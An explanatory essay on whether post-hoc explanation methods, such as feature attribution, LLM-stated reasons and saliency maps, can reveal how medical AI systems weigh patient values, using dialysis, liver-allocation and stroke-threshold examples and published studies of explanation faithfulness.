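# Can post-hoc explanations show how a medical AI weighs patient values?

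## What would an explanation of a medical AI's value weighting have to show?

Medical AI is software that estimates a patient's risk, reads a scan or recommends a treatment, usually based on patterns in a large body of past data. Its advice often depends not only on medical facts but also on what the patient wants from care, such as a longer life or fewer side effects, and how much of one the patient would give up for the other. People cannot follow the internal workings of most modern systems, so researchers have built tools to explain a finished model's output. Whether those tools can show how a system weighs the things patients care about is easiest to discuss using a specific decision.

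Kidney failure in old age is one example. An older patient who is too ill for a transplant has two main options. The first is dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood. *For some older adults with kidney failure* (Erickson, 2024) describes clinic visits of three to four hours, three times a week, and side effects that include cramping and fatigue. The second is conservative kidney management, in which doctors treat fluid retention, itching and nausea with medicines, without dialysis.

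*Effect of Starting Dialysis Versus Continuing Medical Management on Survival* (Montez-Rath, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) compared these paths in the records of 20,440 US veterans aged 65 or over. Over three years, patients who started dialysis lived on average 77.6 days longer than patients who never started it, and spent 14.7 fewer days at home. These averages are rough, since the study was observational, nearly all the patients were men, and the records lacked an assessment of symptoms at the outset. *Survival of Older Adults Choosing Dialysis or Conservative Kidney Management* (Jongejan, van Buren and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier studies found a smaller survival benefit in people aged 80 or over and in those with several other serious illnesses.

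Suppose two 78-year-old men, Frank and Leon, have the same kidney function, heart disease and prognosis. Frank's wife has dementia and he wants to outlive her, so he wants to live as long as possible, even if that means being in hospital. Leon watched his brother go through dialysis and wants to spend his remaining time in his own house. A hospital's AI system processes both records and recommends dialysis for both men. The advice suits Frank but may well be bad for Leon, even if every medical fact behind it is correct. Leon could fairly ask whether, and how much, his wish to be at home affected the recommendation.

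### Patient values and the four principles

*Values-Based Practice* takes a standard definition of patient values from a manual of evidence-based medicine: "the unique preferences, concerns and expectations each patient brings to a clinical encounter". *Exploring Patient Values in Medical Decision Making* criticises that wording as vague, and it also omits the order of importance, which is essential here. In this section, patient values are what a patient wants from care (length of life, quality of life, independence, avoidance of risk or burden) and how the patient ranks those things. *New Dimensions in Patient–Physician Interaction* comes close to this when it describes health-related values in opposed pairs, such as life against lifestyle, or unpleasant symptoms against possible benefit. Frank and Leon probably want the same things but differ in what they would sacrifice. A value judgement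 is a choice about what matters and how much, which data alone cannot settle.

Many medical ethicists set out doctors' obligations using principlism, the framework of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) summarises its four principles. Autonomy requires respecting the patient's wishes, beneficence requires acting in the patient's interest, nonmaleficence requires avoiding foreseeable harm, and justice requires fairly balancing the good of one person against the good of the public. Each principle holds prima facie, meaning that it is binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation (*Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*).

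The framework has no fixed ranking of the four principles. When they conflict, the clinician has to balance them by reasoning about which should prevail in the case at hand. *Compassionate Principlism* recounts Beauchamp and Childress's example of a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her at the end of her shift. What she should do depends on particulars, such as whether a colleague could step in. Dialysis creates a similar conflict. Beneficence may favour the extra weeks of life, nonmaleficence may count against the fatigue and the time in hospital, and autonomy favours whatever the patient decides once he understands both.

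Patient values are easy to confuse with the four principles. Leon ranks home above survival, which is a patient value. How far his doctor should defer to that ranking when she thinks dialysis would do him good depends on how autonomy and beneficence should be ranked. An AI system's treatment recommendation implies a position on both rankings, even if nobody designed the system that way.

### Two kinds of system

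A predictive model estimates a risk. *Dialysis versus conservative kidney management in older adults* (Scripcariu, Covic and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits Frank and Leon's situation. It uses a patient's age, history of cardiovascular disease and cancer, and eGFR (the estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function) to estimate the probability of death within two years, separately for dialysis and for conservative management. To build such a model, developers gather records of past patients whose outcomes they know, choose a mathematical form, and let a fitting procedure adjust the numbers in it (its parameters) until the output matches what happened as closely as possible. The form can be an equation with a handful of terms or a neural network, which arranges simple calculations in layers and can have millions of parameters. Turning the model's estimate into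 a recommendation also requires a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the hospital recommends a treatment or test.

A large language model (LLM) gives its recommendation in words. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) divides LLM training into two phases. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters. In fine-tuning, paid contractors write examples of good answers for the model to learn from, and human raters rank the model's own answers to sample requests. The developers use those rankings to train another model that scores answers, and they adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher.

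Value judgements enter both kinds of system at several stages, but they are harder to locate in an LLM. The kidney model has no input for what the patient wants, so it returns the same figures for Frank and Leon, and any weighing of survival against time at home happens outside the model. An LLM can turn laboratory results and a sentence about Leon's brother into advice in a single step, and nobody can separate its assessment of the facts from its weighing of values.

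### Black boxes and explanations

Neural networks and LLMs are black boxes, meaning that people can inspect their inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for this. Experts cannot say how the training data produced the parameters, and they cannot tell by inspection why those parameters turn a given input into a given output. An inherently interpretable model, such as a points score on a ward chart or a decision tree with a few branches, avoids this problem because its formula or rules are simple enough to serve as the explanation.

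For black boxes, developers use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate step after training produces an account of the model's output. A saliency map, for example, is an image overlay that scores how much each region of a scan affected the output. Feature attribution divides credit for an output among the inputs, and might assign 40 per cent of a risk score to age and 10 per cent to eGFR. An LLM's stated reasons fit the definition less well, because the same model writes both the advice and the reasons, but clinicians and patients read them for the same purpose.

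Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the recommendation to Leon, while a global explanation accounts for how the model behaves across patients. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare this distinction to laboratory testing, where doctors know the chemistry that generally produces results but cannot explain any individual result. The distinction matters for values because a weighting is a pattern across choices. Many different weightings could lead to the same recommendation of dialysis, and even a good local explanation covers only that recommendation.

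### Faithful and plausible

Suppose the system attaches a note to its advice for Leon: "Dialysis recommended because the patient has good support at home and hopes for more time with his family." The note reads like something a considerate doctor would write, but suppose a separate program wrote it, having learned from thousands of doctors' letters what such notes look like. The model that made the recommendation never received any information about Leon's family. It recommended dialysis because of a code for the referring hospital, which sent almost every patient to dialysis in the training data, so the reason given in the note is false.

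The example is invented, but models do rely on cues of that kind. Amann and colleagues describe a model at Mount Sinai hospital that had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for intensive-care patients, although it seemed to be identifying high-risk patients from their X-rays.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the usual terms for these two properties. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right. Leon's note is plausible but not faithful. An explanation like "hospital code 14 raised the score" would be faithful but not plausible.

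An explanation can be useful without being faithful to the model's reasoning, as a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg shows. In it, a tool highlights random but meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the meaningful highlights and would make better decisions with the tool than without it, yet no highlight would have anything to do with how the model reached its output. Philosophers dispute whether a helpful explanation has to be faithful, and Hatherley and colleagues think it need not replicate the model's reasoning. But Leon is asking what happened inside the system, so an unfaithful explanation would give him a wrong answer.

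### Three checks

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers can instead treat the explanation as a claim about the model and test it. Three such tests recur in the research on medical AI, under various names.

The changed-model check tests whether the explanation changes when the model does. A researcher scrambles the model's learned parameters, which reduces its output to noise, and runs the explanation tool again. If the new explanation looks much like the old one, the old one cannot have depended on anything the model learned. Hatherley and colleagues cite critics who hold that explanation tools can produce reassuring accounts even of untrained models. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related rule, that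 two models which make the same decisions should receive the same explanation. This rule rests on the assumption that the same decisions imply the same reasoning, which seems doubtful where values are concerned. For example, two doctors can both send Frank to dialysis, one because he asked for it and the other because she sends everyone.

In the altered-input check, the researcher changes the inputs that the explanation ranks as important and sees whether the output changes too. If the explanation attributes Leon's recommendation mostly to his heart disease, deleting the heart disease from his record should change the recommendation, while deleting a low-ranked input should not. For patient values, the natural test is to replace Leon's wishes with Frank's, keep everything else in Leon's record fixed, and compare the two outputs. However, inputs interact. A wish to stay at home might have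 no effect when the expected gain from dialysis is large but determine the recommendation when the gain is small, so a single deletion can make an input seem more or less important than it is.

The new-case check tests whether the explanation predicts what the model will do with new patients. Researchers can use forward simulation, in which people see an input and the explanation, then predict the model's output without seeing it. Someone who has read that the system favours survival over time at home should be able to predict its recommendation for an 85-year-old woman with cancer who dreads hospitals. A fair test needs a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation, since a doctor might guess correctly from medical knowledge alone.

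All three can expose a bad explanation with one counter-example, but proving an explanation good would require testing every possible input. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation simpler than the model to be wrong somewhere, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular task and set of inputs than whether it is faithful at all. They hold inherently interpretable models to the same tests, treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be checked.

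### How much one value counts against another

An explanation could do well on all three checks and still not tell Leon how much weight the AI gives a day in a facility relative to a day at home. The veterans' figures allow a crude illustration of why this matters. If every day alive is spent either at home or in a facility (a hospital or care home), then dialysis means, on average, about 15 fewer days at home and about 92 more in a facility (77.6 plus 14.7). Let a day at home be worth 1 and a day in a facility be worth *v*. Dialysis is the better choice when 92.3 × *v* is greater than 14.7, or when *v* is above roughly 0.16. Frank, who might put *v* at 0.5, should accept. Leon, who might put it at 0.1, should decline. The calculation ignores the hours at the clinic and the fatigue afterwards, which would both raise the threshold, but it shows that the two men can agree on every fact and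 still disagree about dialysis because they value a day in a facility differently.

Specialists in medical decision analysis have measured such quantities in patients for decades. Yu and colleagues describe the discipline's basic step as separating the probability of each outcome from its utility, the value a person attaches to it. To measure utility with a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how much time in good health the patient would accept in place of a longer period in a worse state. In a standard gamble, the patient chooses between living in the worse state for certain and taking a gamble with probability *p* of normal health and 1 − *p* of death. The interviewer varies *p* until the patient has no preference. That value of *p* is the utility of the worse state, on a scale where death is 0 and normal health is 1.

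A recommendation alone doesn't separate the system's value weighting from its predictions. If the system advises Leon to start dialysis, it may have treated a day in a facility as worth half a day at home, which is Frank's view and not Leon's. Or it may have used a rate close to Leon's own and predicted that he would gain far more time than the average patient. Only in the first case has the system overridden what Leon cares about, but a feature attribution that ranks "expected survival" first is consistent with both. The results of all three checks might be too, since survival drives the output in either case.

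A list of the values a system has considered does not show how much of one it would give up for another. People's ratings of their own values can leave this out too. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of about 800 family-practice patients, living as long as possible and being as comfortable as possible each got a median importance of 10 out of 10. Knowing what the developers trained the system to pursue is not enough either. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses Alice, who must choose between chemotherapy and palliative care and wants to live long enough to see her granddaughter born. A system trained to maximise years of life might still recommend palliative care for her if it estimated that chemotherapy would not give her enough extra time. A system's own statement of its priorities is also weak evidence. Doctors can make choices that do not match the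 values they profess, and Chandak and colleagues note that language models can too.

There may be no single rate. Principlists expect the balance to shift with circumstances, and a system's balance might also shift with the patient's age or the wording of the request. An explanation would then have to show how the rate varies and what changes it. For Leon, the most important question is whether the rate changes when he tells the system what he wants. A system with one fixed rate for everyone would recommend dialysis to both men, and its explanation could be completely accurate even though Leon's preference had no effect.

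## Where do value judgements enter a medical AI?

A hospital's system could disregard Leon's wish to be at home even if nobody decided that it should. Yu and colleagues argue that human values enter a medical model at every stage of its creation and use, and they find this in short clinical equations as well as LLMs. A post-hoc explanation usually covers one step, from a patient's data to an output. If somebody made a value judgement before or after that step, even a faithful explanation can leave it out.

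### Training data

The kidney model in Frank and Leon's case takes eGFR as an input, and eGFR is itself calculated from a formula. Measuring directly how fast the kidneys filter blood is laborious, so researchers fitted a formula that estimates the rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and a few facts about the patient. Yu and colleagues list the choices involved. Most of the original participants were Black or White, so nobody knew how well the formula worked for many other groups. The developers tried to match the measured rate and had to decide how close was close enough. Doctors then applied cut-offs to the result when deciding on kidney transplants and some prescriptions.

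Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the estimate for race, recorded as Black or non-Black. The adjustment was meant to make the formula more accurate. Major hospitals began to challenge it in 2020, partly because it could delay a transplant. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation, refitted without race, to balance performance and equity. How much accuracy to give up for fairer access to transplants is a value judgement that more creatinine measurements would not have settled.

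Suppose a feature-attribution tool assigns 10 per cent of Leon's risk score to eGFR. That may be correct, but the argument about race and transplants was about how to calculate eGFR, and the tool does not evaluate that calculation.

### The outcome chosen for prediction

Developers also have to choose what the model predicts. Often nobody directly records what they want to predict, such as how much help a patient needs, so they settle for a recorded proxy.

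*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied the consequences of one such choice. US health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The researchers obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, while those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor for consideration. The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race.

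Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. The algorithm used predicted medical costs for the next year as a stand-in for need, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as transport and work, and to mistrust and discrimination in the health system. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between patients with the same score, the proportion of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

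The researchers then trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Either outcome is a defensible target for a programme meant to save money and keep people well, and choosing between them means deciding whom the programme is for.

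If a doctor had asked for an explanation of one Black patient's score, a method such as SHAP would have divided the score among her diagnoses, age, medicines and last year's bills. It could not have attributed any of it to race, which was not an input. It might have shown, correctly, that low spending last year lowered her score, and her doctor could easily have taken that as good news about her health. The explanation could have passed all three checks in the previous section, because it would have been a faithful account of a cost prediction. A note that the score was expected spending would probably have helped the doctor more. Still, measuring the size of the problem required comparing scores, costs and later health across thousands of patients.

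### The liver score, a formula open to inspection

That algorithm was a commercial product, which outsiders can seldom inspect. Some critics of post-hoc explanation want medicine to use inherently interpretable models instead. The UK's scheme for offering donor livers is a useful test of how much such models would help reveal value judgements.

Since 2018, the NHS has offered many donated livers according to a Transplant Benefit Score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the two statistical models behind the score, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. The score uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient. It subtracts the patient's predicted survival without a transplant (need) from their predicted survival with one (utility), and the patient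 with the highest score gets the first offer.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) ran simulated patients through this calculation in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Adding liver cancer to a patient with chronic liver disease lowered the chance of an offer, because the model predicted that cancer would lengthen survival without a transplant. In the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. They were also 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they died or deteriorated.

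The score is built from regressions, whose coefficients a statistician can read, yet the fault went unnoticed for years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suggest in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this was because patients with and without cancer have separate sets of regressions, fitted to different groups of people. The problem was not obvious from the coefficients, and it took a simulated population to reveal it.

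The score's second problem concerns age. It counts only five years of survival because longer follow-up data were not readily available to the developers. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient would gain 32 years and the older one 11. But if every figure is capped at five years, the gains become 2 and 4, and the older patient gets the liver.

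The score's predictions for real patients assessed in Edinburgh follow this pattern. Median predicted survival without a transplant was 861 days for patients aged 25 to 49 and 263 days for those aged 60 or over, while predicted survival after a transplant was almost the same for both groups (1,573 and 1,599 days). As Narayanan and colleagues point out, the cap makes predicted survival after a transplant similar for nearly everyone, so the score mostly ranks patients by how soon they would die without one. That principle is respectable, but it differs from the scheme's stated aim of gaining the most years of life. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60.

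In 2015, before the scheme began, a patient group had warned in a submission that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients gain. Anyone could work this out from the definition of the outcome, without seeing the coefficients.

A defender of interpretable models could reply that a score with 28 inputs and several regressions was never simple enough to count as one. This is partly right, and Narayanan and colleagues call the score too complex for doctors or patients to follow in their heads. They also recall a case in which a readable model would be safer. A model of pneumonia risk treated asthma as lowering the chance of complications, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they did better. Researchers spotted the error before anyone used the model, and a visible coefficient makes that kind of error easier to find. But simplifying the liver score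 would not have fixed the age problem, because a formula with three inputs and a five-year cap would still undervalue the young.

In *"Just" accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) use the example of liver transplantation to argue that fairness in allocating scarce treatment requires explainable algorithms, partly so that people can detect bias. The British experience supports that goal but suggests that explaining individual scores is a weak way to reach it. The *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered the age effect by using an online calculator built by a surgeon and his team. She learned more from seeing how the score behaved than from the health service, which had repeatedly told her she would not understand.

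In October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score, which addressed the bias against patients with cancer, but it kept the five-year cap. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint response, seven patient organisations complained that the weight given to each variable was still unclear. They asked the NHS to count years of life beyond the cap and to include quality of life on the waiting list, which the score leaves out. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee reviewing the scheme had finished its work and that Ian Rowe, one of the critics who had exposed the cancer problem, would jointly lead the implementation of changes.

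### The penalty for each kind of error

Once developers have chosen an outcome to predict, they need a rule for scoring the model's mistakes during training. A model that predicts strokes can miss a patient who goes on to have one, or raise a false alarm about a patient who does not. The usual rule counts both mistakes equally. With enough data, the model's scores then approximate real probabilities, so about 18 in 100 patients with a score of 0.18 have a stroke.

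Developers who consider a missed stroke worse than a false alarm can make each stroke case count *w* times in training. For a patient whose true risk is *p*, the output that minimises the total penalty under the standard logarithmic rule is then *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*). For a true risk of 0.18, the output is about 0.40 with *w* = 3 and about 0.66 with *w* = 9.

The patient is the same in both figures. A feature-attribution tool applied to the 0.66 would still divide the score among inputs such as age and blood pressure. It would not show the developers' opinion that missing a stroke is nine times as bad as a false alarm, even though that opinion more than tripled the score.

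### The decision threshold

A patient's own view of a treatment's benefit and harm implies a decision threshold. Suppose a drug prevents strokes but causes dizziness and requires regular clinic visits. Let *p* be the patient's risk of a stroke without the drug. Let *benefit* be how much good the drug does, on average, for someone who would otherwise have had a stroke, and let *harm* be how much it costs someone who would not have had one anyway. Treatment is worthwhile when the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm:

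*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm

Multiplying out the right-hand side and moving the terms in *p* to the left gives *p* × (benefit + harm) > harm. The threshold *t*, the risk above which the patient should take the drug, is therefore:

*t* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The risk threshold for treatment depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives both Frank and Leon a stroke risk of 0.18. Frank dreads a stroke that would stop him looking after his wife and doesn't mind clinics, so he puts the benefit of the drug at nine times the harm. His threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10, and he should take the drug because his risk is higher than that. Leon hates clinics and puts the benefit at three times the harm, which raises his threshold to 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25, so he should not take it.

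| | Predicted risk | Benefit to harm | Threshold | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.18 | 9 to 1 | 0.10 | Take the drug |
| Leon | 0.18 | 3 to 1 | 0.25 | Do not take it |

If the model's inputs are the same for both men, an explanation of the 0.18 will be the same for both. That explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model without showing why one man should take the drug and the other should not, because the difference arises after the model has produced its output.

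We can infer a value judgement from a fixed threshold. A hospital that gives the drug to everyone with a risk above 0.10 is treating all its patients as if they shared Frank's ratio of nine to one. The inference is valid only if the outputs are real probabilities and the hospital chose the threshold by weighing benefit against harm. A cut-off at the 97th percentile, like the one in the care programme, may depend more on the number of places available.

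Developers can also get the same recommendations by putting the ratio into the training penalty and recommending treatment whenever the output exceeds one half. With a weight of nine, the patient's risk of 0.18 becomes 0.66 and he gets the drug, but with a weight of three it becomes 0.40 and he does not. Both designs contain the same value judgement, but a doctor can question a threshold printed in a guideline much more easily than a setting developers used during training.

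Even established thresholds vary by country. Yu and colleagues describe a short but healthy 14-year-old boy, at the 10th percentile for height, whose growth hormone peaked at 8 ng/L in a stimulation test. That is below the US cut-off of 10 but above the cut-off of 7 that many other countries use, so whether he counts as deficient depends partly on where he lives.

### Raters and prompts

Yu and colleagues think that at least as much of the controversy over this boy comes from how each party weighs risks against benefits. The boy might consider two extra centimetres worth the effort, while his endocrinologist might doubt that two years of daily injections are worth little or no gain. His insurer has its own view of the cost. An LLM's default recommendation for him depends partly on the people who rated its answers during fine-tuning.

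Very few people may provide the judgements used to train a model. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, about 40 contractors did this work. OpenAI recruited them through crowdsourcing websites and screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Their influence was large, since raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For Yu and colleagues, the question of which values a model contains therefore becomes a question of whose values they are.

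The rating process also makes those values hard to recover. Suppose a contractor ranks an answer that recommends growth hormone above one that recommends waiting. She may think the treatment is worthwhile, or she may have found the first answer clearer or kinder. The ranking records her preference but not her reason, and the scoring model trained on thousands of such rankings combines these considerations into a single number. This can happen without anyone stating how many centimetres of added height would justify the injections, whereas a hospital that sets a threshold by weighing benefit against harm has to decide that, at least implicitly.

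The user's prompt can then override the default. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the boy's case three times, asking it to take the perspective of his doctor, his insurer or his parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports a similar demonstration by Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors. GPT-4 recommended treatment when prompted as a paediatric endocrinologist, but made a scientifically grounded case for refusing to pay when prompted as an insurance representative.

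Doctors can see the prompts they write, but a company that builds an LLM into its product can add standing instructions that neither doctor nor patient sees. Small changes in these instructions could matter a great deal. Kohane estimates that a 3 per cent fall in insurers' approval rates across the system could redirect billions of dollars. An explanation might accurately cite the boy's hormone level and bone age but omit the instruction that determined the answer.

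### Systems that adapt to the patient

Several ethicists have concluded that medical AI should take each patient's values as an input. Rosalind McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discussed Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. She argued that if a system's value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine risks returning to paternalism, with software instead of doctors determining what is best for the patient. She called for "value-flexible" AI, which would respond to the patient's goals and could prompt doctor and patient to discuss them. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*, similarly argued against relying on thresholds built into diagnostic systems. Because patients differ in how they feel about false positives and false negatives, they argued, clinicians need to learn a patient's attitude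 to these errors before using a risk estimate to make a decision.

In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci (2019) replied that McDougall had overlooked how far machine learning could make medicine more personal and had confused advice with decision-making. A system can supply evidence about survival while the doctor and patient still decide what to do with it. This distinction is sound for a model that only reports a probability. It is less convincing for a ranked list of treatments, since somebody has to choose what to rank them by, and a busy clinic may treat the top item as the decision.

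Practical difficulties remain even if McDougall and Birch are right. Asking patients to put numbers on their preferences takes time, and Yu and colleagues note that the answers change with the wording of the question. Leon may not know whether his ratio is three to one or six to one. At a risk of 0.18, the difference changes the advice, because six to one gives a threshold of about 0.14. A doctor could show him the range of ratios for which the drug makes sense and ask whether his own is clearly inside or outside it.

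The proposal is also better suited to decisions like Leon's choice about a stroke drug, which mostly affects him, than to liver allocation. A liver offered to one patient is unavailable to the next, so the allocation scheme cannot simply adopt each candidate's own view of how much a transplant is worth. Including quality of life, as the charities want, would mean agreeing on a common scale, and Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting years of life for quality can give disabled people lower priority.

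An adjustable threshold also cannot make up for an outcome that the developers left out. Whatever ratio Leon chose, the kidney model would still predict only death and would not estimate how many of his remaining days he would spend at home.

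## What do saliency maps show about a model that reads medical images?

Many medical AI systems read images such as X-rays, retinal photographs and MRI scans, and developers often explain their output with saliency maps. These overlays usually mark in red the regions that most affected the output. Suppose Frank and Leon each have a chest X-ray because kidney failure can cause fluid to collect around the lungs. A neural network gives both images a high score for fluid, and both maps have a red patch at the base of the right lung. Their doctor would probably conclude that the network had found fluid there. Whether she is right depends on how the software produced the patch, and different methods can give very different patches for the same network and X-ray.

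### Gradient maps

The simplest method measures how much the network's score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented maps of this kind for networks that classify images. Let *S* be the network's score for a finding such as fluid, before the software converts it into a probability, and let *x*(*i*) be the brightness of pixel *i*. The value of the map at that pixel is:

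*M*(*i*) = | ∂*S* / ∂*x*(*i*) |

The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which *S* changes as *x*(*i*) changes while every other pixel stays the same. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a pixel that lowers the score when brightened counts as much as one that raises it by the same amount. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), and developers typically use the largest of the three gradients, according to the review *Explainable AI in Healthcare*.

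During training, backpropagation works backwards from the output to calculate how each parameter affects the error. It can also continue back to the pixels and calculate all their gradients in one pass, so there is no need to alter the pixels one at a time.

If a network computes its score from two pixels as *S* = 3*x*(1) + 0.5*x*(2), the gradients are 3 and 0.5 for every image, and they describe the network completely. In a deep network, the gradient at one pixel depends on all the others, and it describes only the effect of tiny changes to one particular image. This can make a saliency map misleading when the network's response to a strong sign levels off. Once the fluid is obvious, brightening one of its pixels might barely change the score, and the map would then be dark over the most important evidence.

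Integrated Gradients is a variant meant to fix this. The software starts from a blank image and brightens it in steps until it becomes the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way, then multiplies that average by the total change in the pixel's brightness. Raw gradient maps also tend to be speckled, so another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

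### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser method for convolutional neural networks. These networks slide small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one pattern appears at each position. Later layers apply filters to those grids, so they detect more complex patterns. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.

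Let *A*(*k*, *i*) be the value of feature map *k* at position *i*, and let *Z* be the number of positions in the grid. The software first calculates a weight *a*(*k*) for each feature map by averaging the gradient of the score over all positions:

*a*(*k*) = (1 / *Z*) × the sum over *i* of ∂*S* / ∂*A*(*k*, *i*)

It then adds the feature maps together using those weights, and replaces any negative total with zero. The heat *H* at position *i* is:

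*H*(*i*) = max(0, the sum over *k* of *a*(*k*) × *A*(*k*, *i*))

Suppose there are only two feature maps. One responds to hazy areas and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to ribs and has a weight of −0.2. Where the haze map has a value of 4 and the rib map has a value of 0, the heat is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Where the haze map has a value of 0 and the rib map has a value of 3, the weighted sum is −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, so the heat is 0.

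Finally, the software stretches the grid to fit the scan. A typical grid is 14 by 14 and a chest X-ray is about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, so each cell covers roughly 20,000 pixels. The red patch on Leon's X-ray has smooth edges because of this stretching, so they don't show where the edges of the fluid are.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the changed-model check to these methods and several others. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back in 17 stages. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

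The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the scrambling went on, but the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed nearly the same. Guided Backprop works like a gradient map but sets negative gradients to zero at each step backward through the model, to make the picture sharper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map.

A saliency map that looks much the same after the network's weights are scrambled cannot help a developer find out what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained network. On an X-ray, a map like this would trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and a doctor could easily mistake the familiar anatomy for evidence of sound reasoning.

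In the Integrated Gradients map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of scrambling, although the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost immediately. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are noise.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training images' labels, so that the network could only memorise the labels. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of each digit. The medical equivalent would be training a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and getting much the same explanations as from a network trained on the real ones.

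The test's results for individual methods are less reliable than the idea behind it, because they depend partly on how researchers measure similarity and which images they use. By a common measure, the structural similarity index, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Plain and guided gradients both highlighted that object, and both passed the test. Part of the original result may come from using pictures with one object on a plain background, where almost any map will cover the object, whatever the network has learned.

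### Tests on chest X-rays

Despite these warnings, much of the research on saliency maps in medicine has relied on inspecting them by eye, as Brima and Atemkeng (2024) point out in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*. The best-known measurements date from 2020 to 2022 and cover convolutional networks of that period.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and one of 14,863 for pneumonia. They trained networks to detect each condition, then measured how well the maps matched areas experts had marked. They scored the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked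 one.

For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the condition scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the methods scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw boxes around it scored 0.596.

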